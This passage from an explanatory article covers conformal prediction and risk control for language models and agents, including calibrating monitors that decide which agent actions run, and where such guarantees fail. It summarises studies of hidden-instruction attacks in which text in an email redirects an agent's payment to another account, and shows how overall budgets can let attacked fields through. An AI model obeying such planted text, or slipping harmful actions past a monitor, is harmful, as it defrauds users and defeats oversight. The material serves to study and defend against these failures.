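The most common version is split conformal prediction, which splits the calibration data from the data used to train the model. Calibrating on the training data would make the model's errors look smaller than they are, because a model fits its own training data too well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the steps. Let α be the allowed error rate and n the number of calibration cases, which here are past requests where the customer confirmed which backup they meant.

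1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y looks wrong for input x. Here it is 1 minus the model's probability for backup y.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

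With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the shortlist contains every backup with a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives 80% to Monday's backup, 15% to Tuesday's and almost nothing to the rest, the shortlist contains Monday's and Tuesday's, so the agent asks.

For numerical answers, a common score is the distance between the answer and the model's prediction, which gives an interval of the same width for every input. The coverage guarantee holds for any score and any model, but a bad score produces sets too large to be useful. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that ranking answers by their true probability given the input produces the smallest sets on average. The score in the backup example ranks answers this way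 if the model's probabilities are right.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only the ranks of the scores. Take the 1,000 calibration scores and add the score of the true answer in the new case, which nobody knows yet. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to come anywhere in the order from 1st to 1,001st. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) The shortlist contains the true answer exactly when this score is no higher than the 901st smallest calibration score, which means when it is among the 901 smallest of all 1,001. Therefore

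P(the set contains the true answer) = 901/1,001 ≈ 90.01%

In general, the probability is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because k is rounded up, and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Without the extra 1 in the formula for k, k would be 900 and the probability would be 89.9%, just short of the target.

The argument depends only on exchangeability, not on how good the model is or how hard the requests are. Exchangeability fails if, for example, customers start to word their requests differently.

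### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee is an average over both new requests and calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one calibration set. That set determines the share of future requests that the shortlists will cover, which may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases and continuous scores, this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. In the example these are 901 and 100, which gives a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%, and nearly half give coverage below 90%.

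An operator who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. This stronger claim requires independent cases. If the cases are only exchangeable, they could all share some unusual condition, and then a larger calibration set would not bring the coverage closer to the target.

Coverage can also differ greatly between groups of requests. Suppose a group makes up 5% of requests and its coverage is only 50%. Overall coverage is still 90% if the other requests have 92.1%:

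0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92.1% ≈ 90%

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

Acting only on shortlists with one entry creates another such group. If shortlists have 90% coverage and 60% of them have a single entry, all the errors could be among that 60%, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The agent would then delete the wrong backup in one of every six deletions it makes without asking.

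### How low the error rate can go

The rank k cannot be higher than n, because there are only n calibration scores. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to

α ≥ 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 calibration cases, the lowest error rate that allows an informative prediction set is 1 in 1,001. If the operator asks for a lower rate, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the set contains every possible answer.

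| Allowed error rate | Fewest cases for an informative set | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 3 million |

The rule of three also gives the last column. With the fewest possible calibration cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score. The error rate on future cases is above p only if all n calibration scores fell below the level that a share p of future scores exceed. This is as likely as a system with failure rate p passing n tests. With 999,999 calibration cases, the error rate averages 1 in a million over possible calibration sets, but the operator's own set has a 37% chance of giving a higher rate.

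Unlike failure-free testing, conformal calibration does not require the model to have made no errors. If the model was badly wrong in some cases, the threshold rises to allow for them. But when the threshold is the worst score in a million cases, one request that the model got completely wrong can raise it enough to put all 20 backups on every shortlist. Collecting a million cases would also take an operator almost seven years at 400 backup deletions a day, each with a confirmed answer.

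A better algorithm would not remove the 1/(n + 1) limit. Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof that any method whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction. The limit applies to any such method that also ignores the order of the calibration cases and makes no random choices.

### No guarantee for a single input

A customer about to lose a backup wants 90% coverage for their own request, and accurate shortlists for other customers don't help them. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can guarantee coverage for an individual request without assumptions about the data's distribution.

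The theorem applies when inputs vary so finely that any exact input has zero probability. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at each input, for every possible distribution of cases, must then include each possible answer with at least 90% probability at every input, so the average shortlist would contain at least 18 of the 20 backups. For numerical answers, the interval's expected length is infinite. An operator could do equally well by ignoring the request and listing all the backups nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

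Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by planting a rare case:

1. Choose any request x and any backup y, however implausible. For "the old backup", y could be one made this morning.
2. Imagine a second world that is the same as the real one, except that one case in a billion is a planted case, in which the request is x and the right answer is y. The real world has zero probability of producing exactly x, so in the second world y is always the right answer to x.
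3. The guarantee covers every distribution, including this one. In the second world, the shortlist for x must therefore include y at least 90% of the time.
4. A thousand calibration cases from the second world have at most a 1 in a million chance of containing a planted case. Without one, they look just like cases from the real world, so the method treats them in the same way. In the real world too, the shortlist for x must include y at least 89.9999% of the time.
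5. Making the planted case rarer still brings this figure as close to 90% as anyone likes.

Real requests are text, so each exact wording has some small probability. The argument still works, with almost no loss, for any wording too rare to appear among the calibration cases.

The theorem implies that a method that protects against hidden exceptions everywhere has to give useless answers even when the real distribution is smooth and simple. Statisticians can avoid this by assuming something about the distribution, for example that similar inputs have similar answers. They can then approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows, but the claim of coverage depends on how well the assumption holds.

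Tibshirani and colleagues reach the same result through hypothesis testing. For each candidate answer, conformal prediction adds the new case with that answer to the calibration data and tests whether the combined cases look exchangeable. The prediction set contains the answers the test does not reject. Coverage fails when the test rejects the true answer, and the set is small when the test has high power, meaning it usually rejects wrong answers.

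To guarantee coverage at a particular input, the test must remain valid for every possible relationship between that input and its answer. One possibility is that all 20 backups are equally likely to be the answer. Calibration data that never include this input cannot rule that out, so the test can reject a randomly chosen backup at most 10% of the time. The set must therefore contain at least 90% of the possible answers on average. This result is a special case of a theorem on the limits of tests that Kraft published in 1955. The argument here gives a short proof that also works for a finite list of answers, but it adds no new restriction on conformal prediction.

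### Every large group is still too many

A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. One simple method achieves this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of its cases (0.5/10). In general, to keep the error rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least δ, this method aims for an overall error rate of αδ.

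This method makes every set larger, without identifying which inputs are hard. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% one. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the method raises the overall target from 90% to 99.9%, which doubles the width. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method that offers this guarantee for all distributions can produce substantially shorter intervals on average.

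The difficulty comes from including every group, however strange. As Hu pointed out about calibration, someone could always form a group from just the model's mistakes. Barber and colleagues therefore also studied limited collections of groups, such as those made up of all the cases within some distance of a given patient. The important quantity is the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can split in every possible way. For groups defined by distance, it is one more than the number of features that describe each case.

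A slightly stronger form of the guarantee is again no better than the simple method if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases. Useful guarantees become possible when the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/(ln n)². Suppose an operator describes each request by 4,096 numbers taken from a language model's internal activations. With 2,047 or fewer labelled cases, guarantees for all groups of similar requests are no better than making every prediction set larger. For groups that make up 10% of requests, the operator would need at least tens of millions of cases, ignoring constant factors. It would need far fewer if it used only ten numbers per request.

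### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest remaining option is to divide the inputs into a few groups in advance and run split conformal prediction within each one. The rank argument applies to each group separately, so the coverage in each is at least 1 − α. Each group needs about 1/α calibration cases of its own before its prediction sets can exclude anything.

Reliable coverage within each group requires many more calibration cases. If an operator divides 1,000 calibration cases equally among 20 groups, each group has 50. The coverage in a group still averages 90% over possible calibration sets, but its standard deviation rises from 0.95 percentage points with all 1,000 cases to 4.1 with 50. With 20 groups, some will probably have coverage well below 90%.

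The groups can also depend on the true answer, which makes it possible to limit a monitor's miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the general method Mondrian conformal prediction. Suppose the operator has records of 99 failures and lets an action run only if the monitor scores it as less suspicious than all of them. By the rank argument, the next failure has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the least suspicious of the 100, so the miss rate is at most 1% on average. The agent fails ten times a day, so collecting 99 failures takes about ten days, whereas collecting enough data for a guarantee about rare failures among all actions takes years.

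The monitor could raise many false alarms, since a single recorded failure that looked harmless could send most of the agent's actions to review. The recorded failures must also be typical. If people find only the ones that look suspicious, the real miss rate will be higher than 1%. The guarantee averages over all kinds of failure, so the monitor could miss every failure of a rare kind.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups and reweightings

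A request can belong to several groups at once, for example when it comes from a new customer and also concerns a backup. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle such overlaps by treating groups as a special case of reweighting. A reweighting f(x) gives some inputs more weight than others. Coverage is right at every input exactly when it is right on average under every possible reweighting:

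average of f(x) × [(1 if the set contains the true answer, otherwise 0) − (1 − α)] = 0, for every f

The impossibility theorem rules out useful sets that meet this condition for every f, so the operator chooses a smaller class of reweightings. If the class contains only the constant function, the result is ordinary marginal coverage. If it contains a function for each group that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the result is coverage within each group. (Multicalibration takes a similar approach to risk scores.)

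The method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input. An ordinary conformal threshold is the value that minimises an asymmetric penalty. With α = 0.1, each calibration score above the threshold adds 0.9 times its distance from the threshold to the penalty, and each score below adds 0.1 times its distance. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the penalty as long as more than a tenth of the scores are above it, so the best value leaves a tenth above. Gibbs and colleagues minimise the same penalty over all threshold functions built from the chosen class. At the minimum, no adjustment in the direction of any f reduces the penalty, so the errors balance under each reweighting f. They include the new case in the fit, with a trial value for its unknown score, so that the result extends to that case by exchangeability.

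For a collection of groups and continuous scores, the coverage within each group is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × (share of cases in the group)]

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of cases is between 90% and 94%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the prediction sets for that group could be far larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in each group. In simulations, ordinary quantile regression, which leaves the new case out of the fit, fell noticeably short of the target coverage when there were 5% or 10% as many features as cases.

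Richer classes need more data. Once the class has as many adjustable parameters as there are cases, including the new one, the fitted function passes through every score and the prediction set contains every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues handle classes with infinitely many dimensions by penalising complicated threshold functions. This makes the guarantee approximate, but their method also estimates the actual coverage under each reweighting.

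### Limiting how much the error rate varies

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, accept that some regions will have too many errors and limit how common these regions can be. They pick a random point among the inputs and take the average error rate around it, usually giving closer inputs more weight. If a is this local error rate, their guarantee is

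(average of a^k over random points)^(1/k) ≤ α

For k = 1, this limits only the average local error rate. A higher k puts more weight on the worst regions. The chance that a random point has a local error rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. With α = 10%, the chance of a local error rate of 20% or more is at most 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

For k = 2, the method assigns two calibration cases to each random point, weights them by closeness, and counts how often the sets miss both. As in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of paired programs, double errors become more common when the same average risk is concentrated, so the mean error rate has to be below α if the rate differs between regions.

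Lee and Ren tested this on simulated data with 2,000 calibration cases and an allowed error rate of 20%. In one setting, the answers were five times as spread out for the top fifth of inputs as for the rest. A correctly centred interval of constant width that covers 80% of all cases would miss about 72% of the answers in the top fifth and 7% in the rest. With a score that ignored the difference in spread, split conformal prediction had high error rates for some inputs, probably those in the top fifth. The new method reduced the error rate for most inputs by widening the intervals. With a score that adjusted to the spread, the two methods gave similar intervals, so improving the score can also provide much of the benefit.

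Higher values of k need far more data to give intervals of a practical width, and Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes. The guarantee also does not identify the regions where the error rate is high. With α = 10% and k = 2, up to a quarter of random points can have a local error rate of 20% or more. All the agent's irreversible actions could lie in these regions, unless the operator draws more of the random points from among those actions.

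## Conformal risk control for language models and agents

Conformal prediction limits how often a shortlist misses the right answer, and it treats every miss alike. An operator may care more about how many failed actions an agent carries out, or how much harm they cause. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to losses of this kind.

### Choosing the threshold

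Suppose a monitor gives every proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out only those with a score of at most τ. For each of n calibration actions, let Lᵢ(τ) be the loss that the threshold τ would have led to. In the simplest case the loss is 1 if the action runs and fails, and 0 if it succeeds or goes to a person. It can also be a cost, provided that it never exceeds a known maximum B. The operator picks the highest τ for which

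[L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget. The extra B treats the next action as if it will go as badly as possible.

For example, an operator might have data on 9,999 irreversible actions, ten of which were failures, and a budget of 1 in 2,000. With B = 1, the number of failures that run, plus one, can be at most 5 out of 10,000, so the threshold can let at most four of the ten run. The operator sorts the failures by score and sets τ just below the fifth-lowest score.

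Conformal risk control guarantees that the expected loss on the next action is at most α if the actions are exchangeable. An operator who already knew how the next action would turn out could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 actions within α. Because the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss under that threshold would be at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the formula uses the largest possible loss for the next action, and a stricter threshold never increases a loss.

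For independent cases and losses that change smoothly enough, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so it is only slightly below the limit α when n is large. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to use some of the remaining gap. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is a missed answer, and its limitations also apply to conformal risk control. With B = 1, no limit below 1/(n + 1) is achievable. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a model missed in medical images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many single splits must therefore have exceeded 10%.

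*CARE* (Bedi, Lin et al., 2026) applies the method to medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the system flags low-scoring sentences for a clinician. The loss is 1 if a summary contains any unsupported sentence that the system did not flag. With a limit of 15% on the expected loss, the measured loss on five datasets was between 5.7% and 12.8%, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. GPT-5 produced the calibration labels, so the guarantee covers errors as GPT-5 labels them. In 46 documents annotated by clinicians, the system flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians had found to be unsupported.

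Bedi and colleagues also warn against adding filters after calibration. To find omissions, their system shows a clinician the source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary. If the threshold for "missing" is added after the importance threshold has been calibrated, it can hide real omissions that the importance filter alone would have shown, and the guarantee no longer holds. Bedi and colleagues therefore calibrate the two thresholds together.

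### All actions, or only those that run

The loss in the agent example is zero whenever an action goes to a person. The budget therefore limits failures as a share of all proposed actions, which is different from the failure rate among the actions that run. With 10,000 proposed actions and a budget of 1%, the guarantee always permits 100 failures:

| Actions that run | Failures permitted | Failure rate among actions that run |
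|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |

A monitor with uninformative scores can produce the last row. If half of an agent's proposed actions would fail and the monitor's scores are random, conformal risk control meets the 1% budget by letting about 2% of the actions run, and half of those fail.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish marginal deployment risk, which is the expected loss from released cases averaged over all cases, from selective deployment risk, which is the average loss per released case. They recommend controlling marginal risk when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and selective risk when only low-risk cases should be released. An insurer who pays for the agent's mistakes might be content with a limit on marginal risk, but a customer whose request has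 just gone through without review wants a limit on selective risk.

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) put a risk monitor in front of an agent that operates a phone, and calibrate the monitor with conformal risk control. Their formula measures harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. They tell users that a setting of 1% means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula guarantees this only if the agent executes every proposed action.

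Released-case risk is harder to control because raising the threshold can increase or decrease it. If one of three released answers is wrong, the error rate is 33%. Releasing a fourth answer lowers it to 25% if that answer is right and raises it to 50% if it is wrong. The proof above requires losses that never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the budget.

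Bai and Jin avoid this problem with e-values. From the calibration data, they compute a number E ≥ 0 for each new case, built so that the expected product of E and the case's unknown loss is at most 1. If the operator releases only cases where E is at least 1/α, each released case's loss is at most α × E × loss. The average of that quantity is at most α, which controls the marginal risk. To control the selective risk, they put the same numbers through the kind of procedure statisticians use to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. Other recent proposals have weaker guarantees or need stronger assumptions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on the chosen settings changing little when one calibration case is removed.

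### How much a system must withhold

A target for released-case error can be out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with statistics. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the least that any system must withhold. Let μ be the model's average error on all cases, measured from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of cases released. The released cases contribute at most α × p to the average, if the system meets its target. The withheld cases contribute at most 1 × (1 − p), because no error exceeds 1. So

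μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In one of Kotte's tests, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.24 when it extracted names from news text. To meet a target of 0.10, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of cases (0.14/0.90). A 3-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.42 and would have to withhold at least 35.6%.

Only a perfect score can reach this minimum. If 240 of 1,000 answers are completely wrong and the rest are right, withholding 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 errors in 844 answers, just under 10%. Withholding answers at random would leave the error at 24%, however many were withheld. Neither more calibration data nor a sharper statistical bound can lower the minimum, so an operator should measure μ first.

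Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets that covered extracting names, extracting structured data, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% for structured data to 80% for one set of factual questions. They were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about current frontier models, though the formula applies to any model.

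Kotte then looked for a threshold that would keep the released-case error within the target with 90% confidence, whereas ordinary conformal risk control gives a guarantee on average. The search starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until a test fails. Kotte applied it to 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets between 5% and 20%. The simplest statistical test certified 51 combinations (7.1%), one that accounts for the variance of the errors certified 72 (10.1%), and one based on betting certified 80 (11.2%). On separate test data, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target in the main run, and about 1 in 300 did over five runs.

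In the betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, one case after another, that the released-case error is below the target. Each right answer adds a little to the gambler's money, and each wrong one takes some away. If the true error is at or above the target, the gambler does not gain money on average and has at most a 10% chance of ever turning $1 into $10. Reaching $10 therefore justifies certification at 90% confidence.

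Most failures to certify came from high error rates combined with weak scores. The best general-purpose score was the agreement among ten answers to the same question, which ranked right answers above wrong ones up to 82% of the time. Scores based on the probabilities of single tokens often ranked answers about as well as guessing would. Using several scores together improved the ranking slightly but did not allow any additional combinations to be certified.

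A certificate also applies only to data like the calibration data. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another for the same task, such as a harder collection of factual questions. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among released cases exceeded the 10% target. The models' average error on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so by the formula any valid system would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers.

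### Recipients, payments and passwords

Averages can also hide failures inside a single action. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice, and hidden text in an email tells it to send the money to a different account. If the agent complies, the account number in the payment call is wrong, but the other fields, such as the amount and reference, are correct. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of tool calls into roles. "Target" fields specify where something goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, and other roles include credentials, commands and content. The paper counts a field as violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

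Let p be a role's share of all fields and V the rate at which violated fields in that role get past the monitor. The role contributes p × V to the overall rate, so a budget of α for the whole guarantees only that

V ≤ α / p

Target fields make up about 12% of the fields in the study, so an overall budget of 1% permits violations in about 8% of target fields (1%/0.12). To guarantee 1% for targets with an overall budget alone, the operator would have to set that budget at 0.12%, and the monitor would block far more harmless content. An overall rate can similarly hide failures among an agent's irreversible actions.

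Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own budget and threshold, which amounts to group-wise conformal calibration with roles as the groups. They tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from two benchmarks of hidden-instruction attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, a single threshold with an overall budget of 10% kept overall violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. On AgentDojo, a single threshold with the same budget allowed violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields, while separate thresholds allowed none. With a 1% budget for target fields, separate thresholds kept violations between 0% and 0.3% for all six models.

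Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs. Separate thresholds cut successful attacks to zero but interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. Task completion fell to 9.9% if the system rejected every flagged call, or to 25.2% if it replaced flagged values with trusted ones. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't include what the agents would have done after a block.

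Credentials were too rare to certify at 1%. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credential fields. By the rule of three, a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires about 300 fields, and there were only about 91 across all six models, enough for a bound of about 3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They saw no violations among credentials, but the certificate covers only the pool as a whole, and the α/p problem applies again within it.

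The certified rate's denominator includes all fields in a role, even harmless ones and those the monitor blocks, so the rate depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, attackers had tampered with about 85% to 94% of target fields. If attackers tampered with only 1% of target fields in real use, a monitor that let every attack through would still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues offer a variant that calibrates only on attacked fields, which avoids this problem if future attacks resemble past ones. They also stress that they certify rates over populations of fields, "not the safety of an individual tool call". Their guarantee does not cover an agent that picks the wrong tool or leaves out a necessary step.

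### Correcting the threshold as conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and adjust the method after every outcome. Let αₜ be the error rate that the method aims for at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. Then

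αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the aim by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ always stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1. The corrections must therefore nearly cancel out over time, and this gives

| average error over T steps − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

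for any sequence of data at all. If the aim starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. The average error is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after about 18,000 steps. In tests on share prices, Gibbs and Candès found that a fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90% coverage.

A long-run average error rate can be close to its target and still include long runs of misses. After 1,800 successes in a row, αₜ has risen from 0.1 to 1, and the method could then miss about 220 times in a row before its sets included every option. The average over the whole period would be 11%, close to the target, but an agent could have deleted a backup at each of those 220 misses.

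The method needs to learn the true answer after every step. Kotte's version for systems that abstain counts a withheld case as zero loss, so it needs outcomes only for released cases, but it then steers the average over all cases and not the released-case error. It exceeded the released-case target in the same number of dataset transfers, 14 of 16, with every step size that Kotte tried. (As printed, Kotte's update makes the threshold stricter after good results and looser after bad ones, the reverse of what is needed, so these runs are weak evidence against the adaptive method itself.)

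Kotte also proves that if conditions can change in any way, no method that learns only from the cases it releases can guarantee a limit on the released-case error at all times and still release anything. Such a method has to release something before it has evidence about the new conditions, and that release may be wrong. A monitor that also learned the outcomes of withheld cases never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers, because it withheld answers whenever it could not certify them.

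Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, develop a monitor of this type for a hospital whose contract limits errors to 5% of released answers, checked continuously. An anytime-valid guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the hospital can check the record whenever it likes and act on what it sees. The method assigns one of Kotte's imaginary gamblers to each of 15 thresholds. An automatic verifier checks every answer, including withheld ones, and the system uses the loosest threshold whose gambler has won enough. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a related anytime-valid guarantee to operators who keep adding calibration data, but only if conditions stay the same.

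With high probability, the failure rate among all answers released so far is then never more than

α + an allowance for drift + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

where N is the number of answers released. The proof assumes that a threshold that is safe stays safe for a while. Operators who doubt this can restart the gamblers at set intervals, at a cost of roughly 100 to 400 cases each time before the system can release anything again.

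In 480 simulated streams from eight specialist benchmarks, neither the monitor nor ordinary conformal risk control exceeded its target, but ordinary conformal risk control released no answers in 26 of 48 settings. Khosravi and Huo also arranged the cases in 16 unfavourable orders, with ten streams for each. Across these 160 streams, their monitor had no violations and adaptive conformal inference had 135, though adaptive conformal inference was not designed to meet this standard. In their results, the monitor released no answers in 9 of the 16 unfavourable orders, although they describe it as the only method tested that was valid and also released answers in every setting.

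These targets were between 5% and 40%, and much lower ones would be hard to reach. When N is 10,000, 1/√N is 1%, which is ten times a budget of 1 in 1,000. Lower targets also slow certification. If the permitted chance of a wrong certificate, δ, is 5%, each of the 15 gamblers must turn $1 into $600. Under the published betting rule, this takes about 2,300 cases without a failure for a target of 5%, but about 6.4 million for a target of 1 in 1,000, because the rule bets very little when the target is low. The proof also allows a larger bet, which would reduce the 6.4 million cases to about 13,000.

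The other obstacle is the verifier, which Khosravi and Huo assume always gives the same verdict on the same answer, as a check of a dosage against a rule does. Their guarantee covers only what the verifier checks. An operator can save money by verifying a random sample of cases, but this slows certification in proportion. Checking only released answers is also valid, but the system can then never move to a looser threshold. An agent's operator may instead have verdicts only on the actions handed to a person for review, because an action that runs without review may fail without anyone noticing.

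### The average of the worst losses

Every guarantee so far concerns an average, in which many small losses can count as much as one disaster. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, for a chosen q.

The agent from the earlier example takes 10,000 irreversible actions a day. Two are wrong backup deletions that cost $50,000 each, and eight are other failures that cost $500 each. The average loss is $10.40 per action. The ten failures make up the worst 1 in 1,000 actions, and their average loss is $10,400.

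Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to this measure. They start from a standard formula for the conditional value at risk of a loss L:

minimum over t of { t + (1/q) × average of max(L − t, 0) }

For any fixed t, the expression in braces is at least as large as the conditional value at risk. An operator can therefore replace each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/q and run ordinary conformal risk control on the new losses. If their average is within the budget, the conditional value at risk is too. The operator must choose t without looking at the calibration data, for example by trying values on a separate set of cases. A bad choice of t makes the threshold stricter than necessary but does not break the guarantee.

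Controlling the risk of rare, expensive failures takes a lot of calibration data, because the extra term B in the formula for the threshold grows by a factor of about 1/q. Suppose the operator wants the worst 1 in 1,000 actions to cost no more than $5,000 on average, and no failure can cost more than $50,000. With t = 0, the extra term contributes $50,000,000/(n + 1), which equals the $5,000 limit when there are n = 9,999 calibration actions. With fewer calibration actions, the operator cannot meet the target even if none of them caused a loss.

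Yeh and colleagues tested their approach on tumour images and on trading with battery storage, not on language models. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses tail losses in language models. For an AI agent, the hardest part may be choosing B, the maximum possible loss. A company can bound the cost of a wrong payment by capping payment size. If nobody can name a maximum for the harm an action could do, the guarantee does not apply.

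## Worst-case bounds for each operation

Conformal guarantees are averages, even when they cover a single group or only the worst losses. A pilot descending through cloud wants to know that this particular landing approach is safe, so aviation regulators limit the risk of each approach under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar limit for each action an AI system takes.

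### Protection levels and alert limits

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. These measurements contain errors, for example because satellite clocks drift or the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere, delays the signals. In the United States, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) measures these errors at ground stations with precisely surveyed positions. It broadcasts corrections to aircraft, along with a standard deviation for the error that may remain in the distance to each satellite after correction.

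The pilot cannot see how wrong the calculated position is, so the receiver computes a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed with a probability of at most about 1 in 10 million. The receiver compares this distance with the alert limit, which the European Space Agency defines as the largest error that the equipment may tolerate without issuing an alert. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the approach is unavailable, even if the actual error is only a metre or two. The most demanding approaches that WAAS supports bring an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot must decide whether to land. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge, 2011) gives a vertical alert limit of 35 metres for these approaches.

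The vertical protection level is

5.33 × √(s₁²σ₁² + s₂²σ₂² + … + sₙ²σₙ²)

where σᵢ is the broadcast standard deviation for satellite i, and sᵢ is the vertical error that results from each metre of error in the distance to that satellite. The factor is 5.33 because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million times.

The values of sᵢ depend on where the satellites are in the sky. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, give an example with eight satellites and a protection level of 33.3 metres. If the receiver loses one satellite near the horizon, the protection level rises to 48.6 metres, and an approach with a 35-metre limit becomes unavailable. The loss also increases the effect of a 25-metre error in the distance to one of the remaining satellites, from a 4-metre shift in the calculated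 height to a 50-metre shift. WAAS has no information about which satellites each aircraft is using, so its bounds must be safe for every allowed combination.

### Average risk and specific risk

For each precision approach, international standards allow a risk of 1 to 2 in 10 million that the position error exceeds the protection level without warning. Pullen and colleagues use the upper figure as the total budget for one type of approach and divide it among the possible causes. A risk of 1 in 10 million would mean one failure in 47.5 years of 150-second approaches flown back to back.

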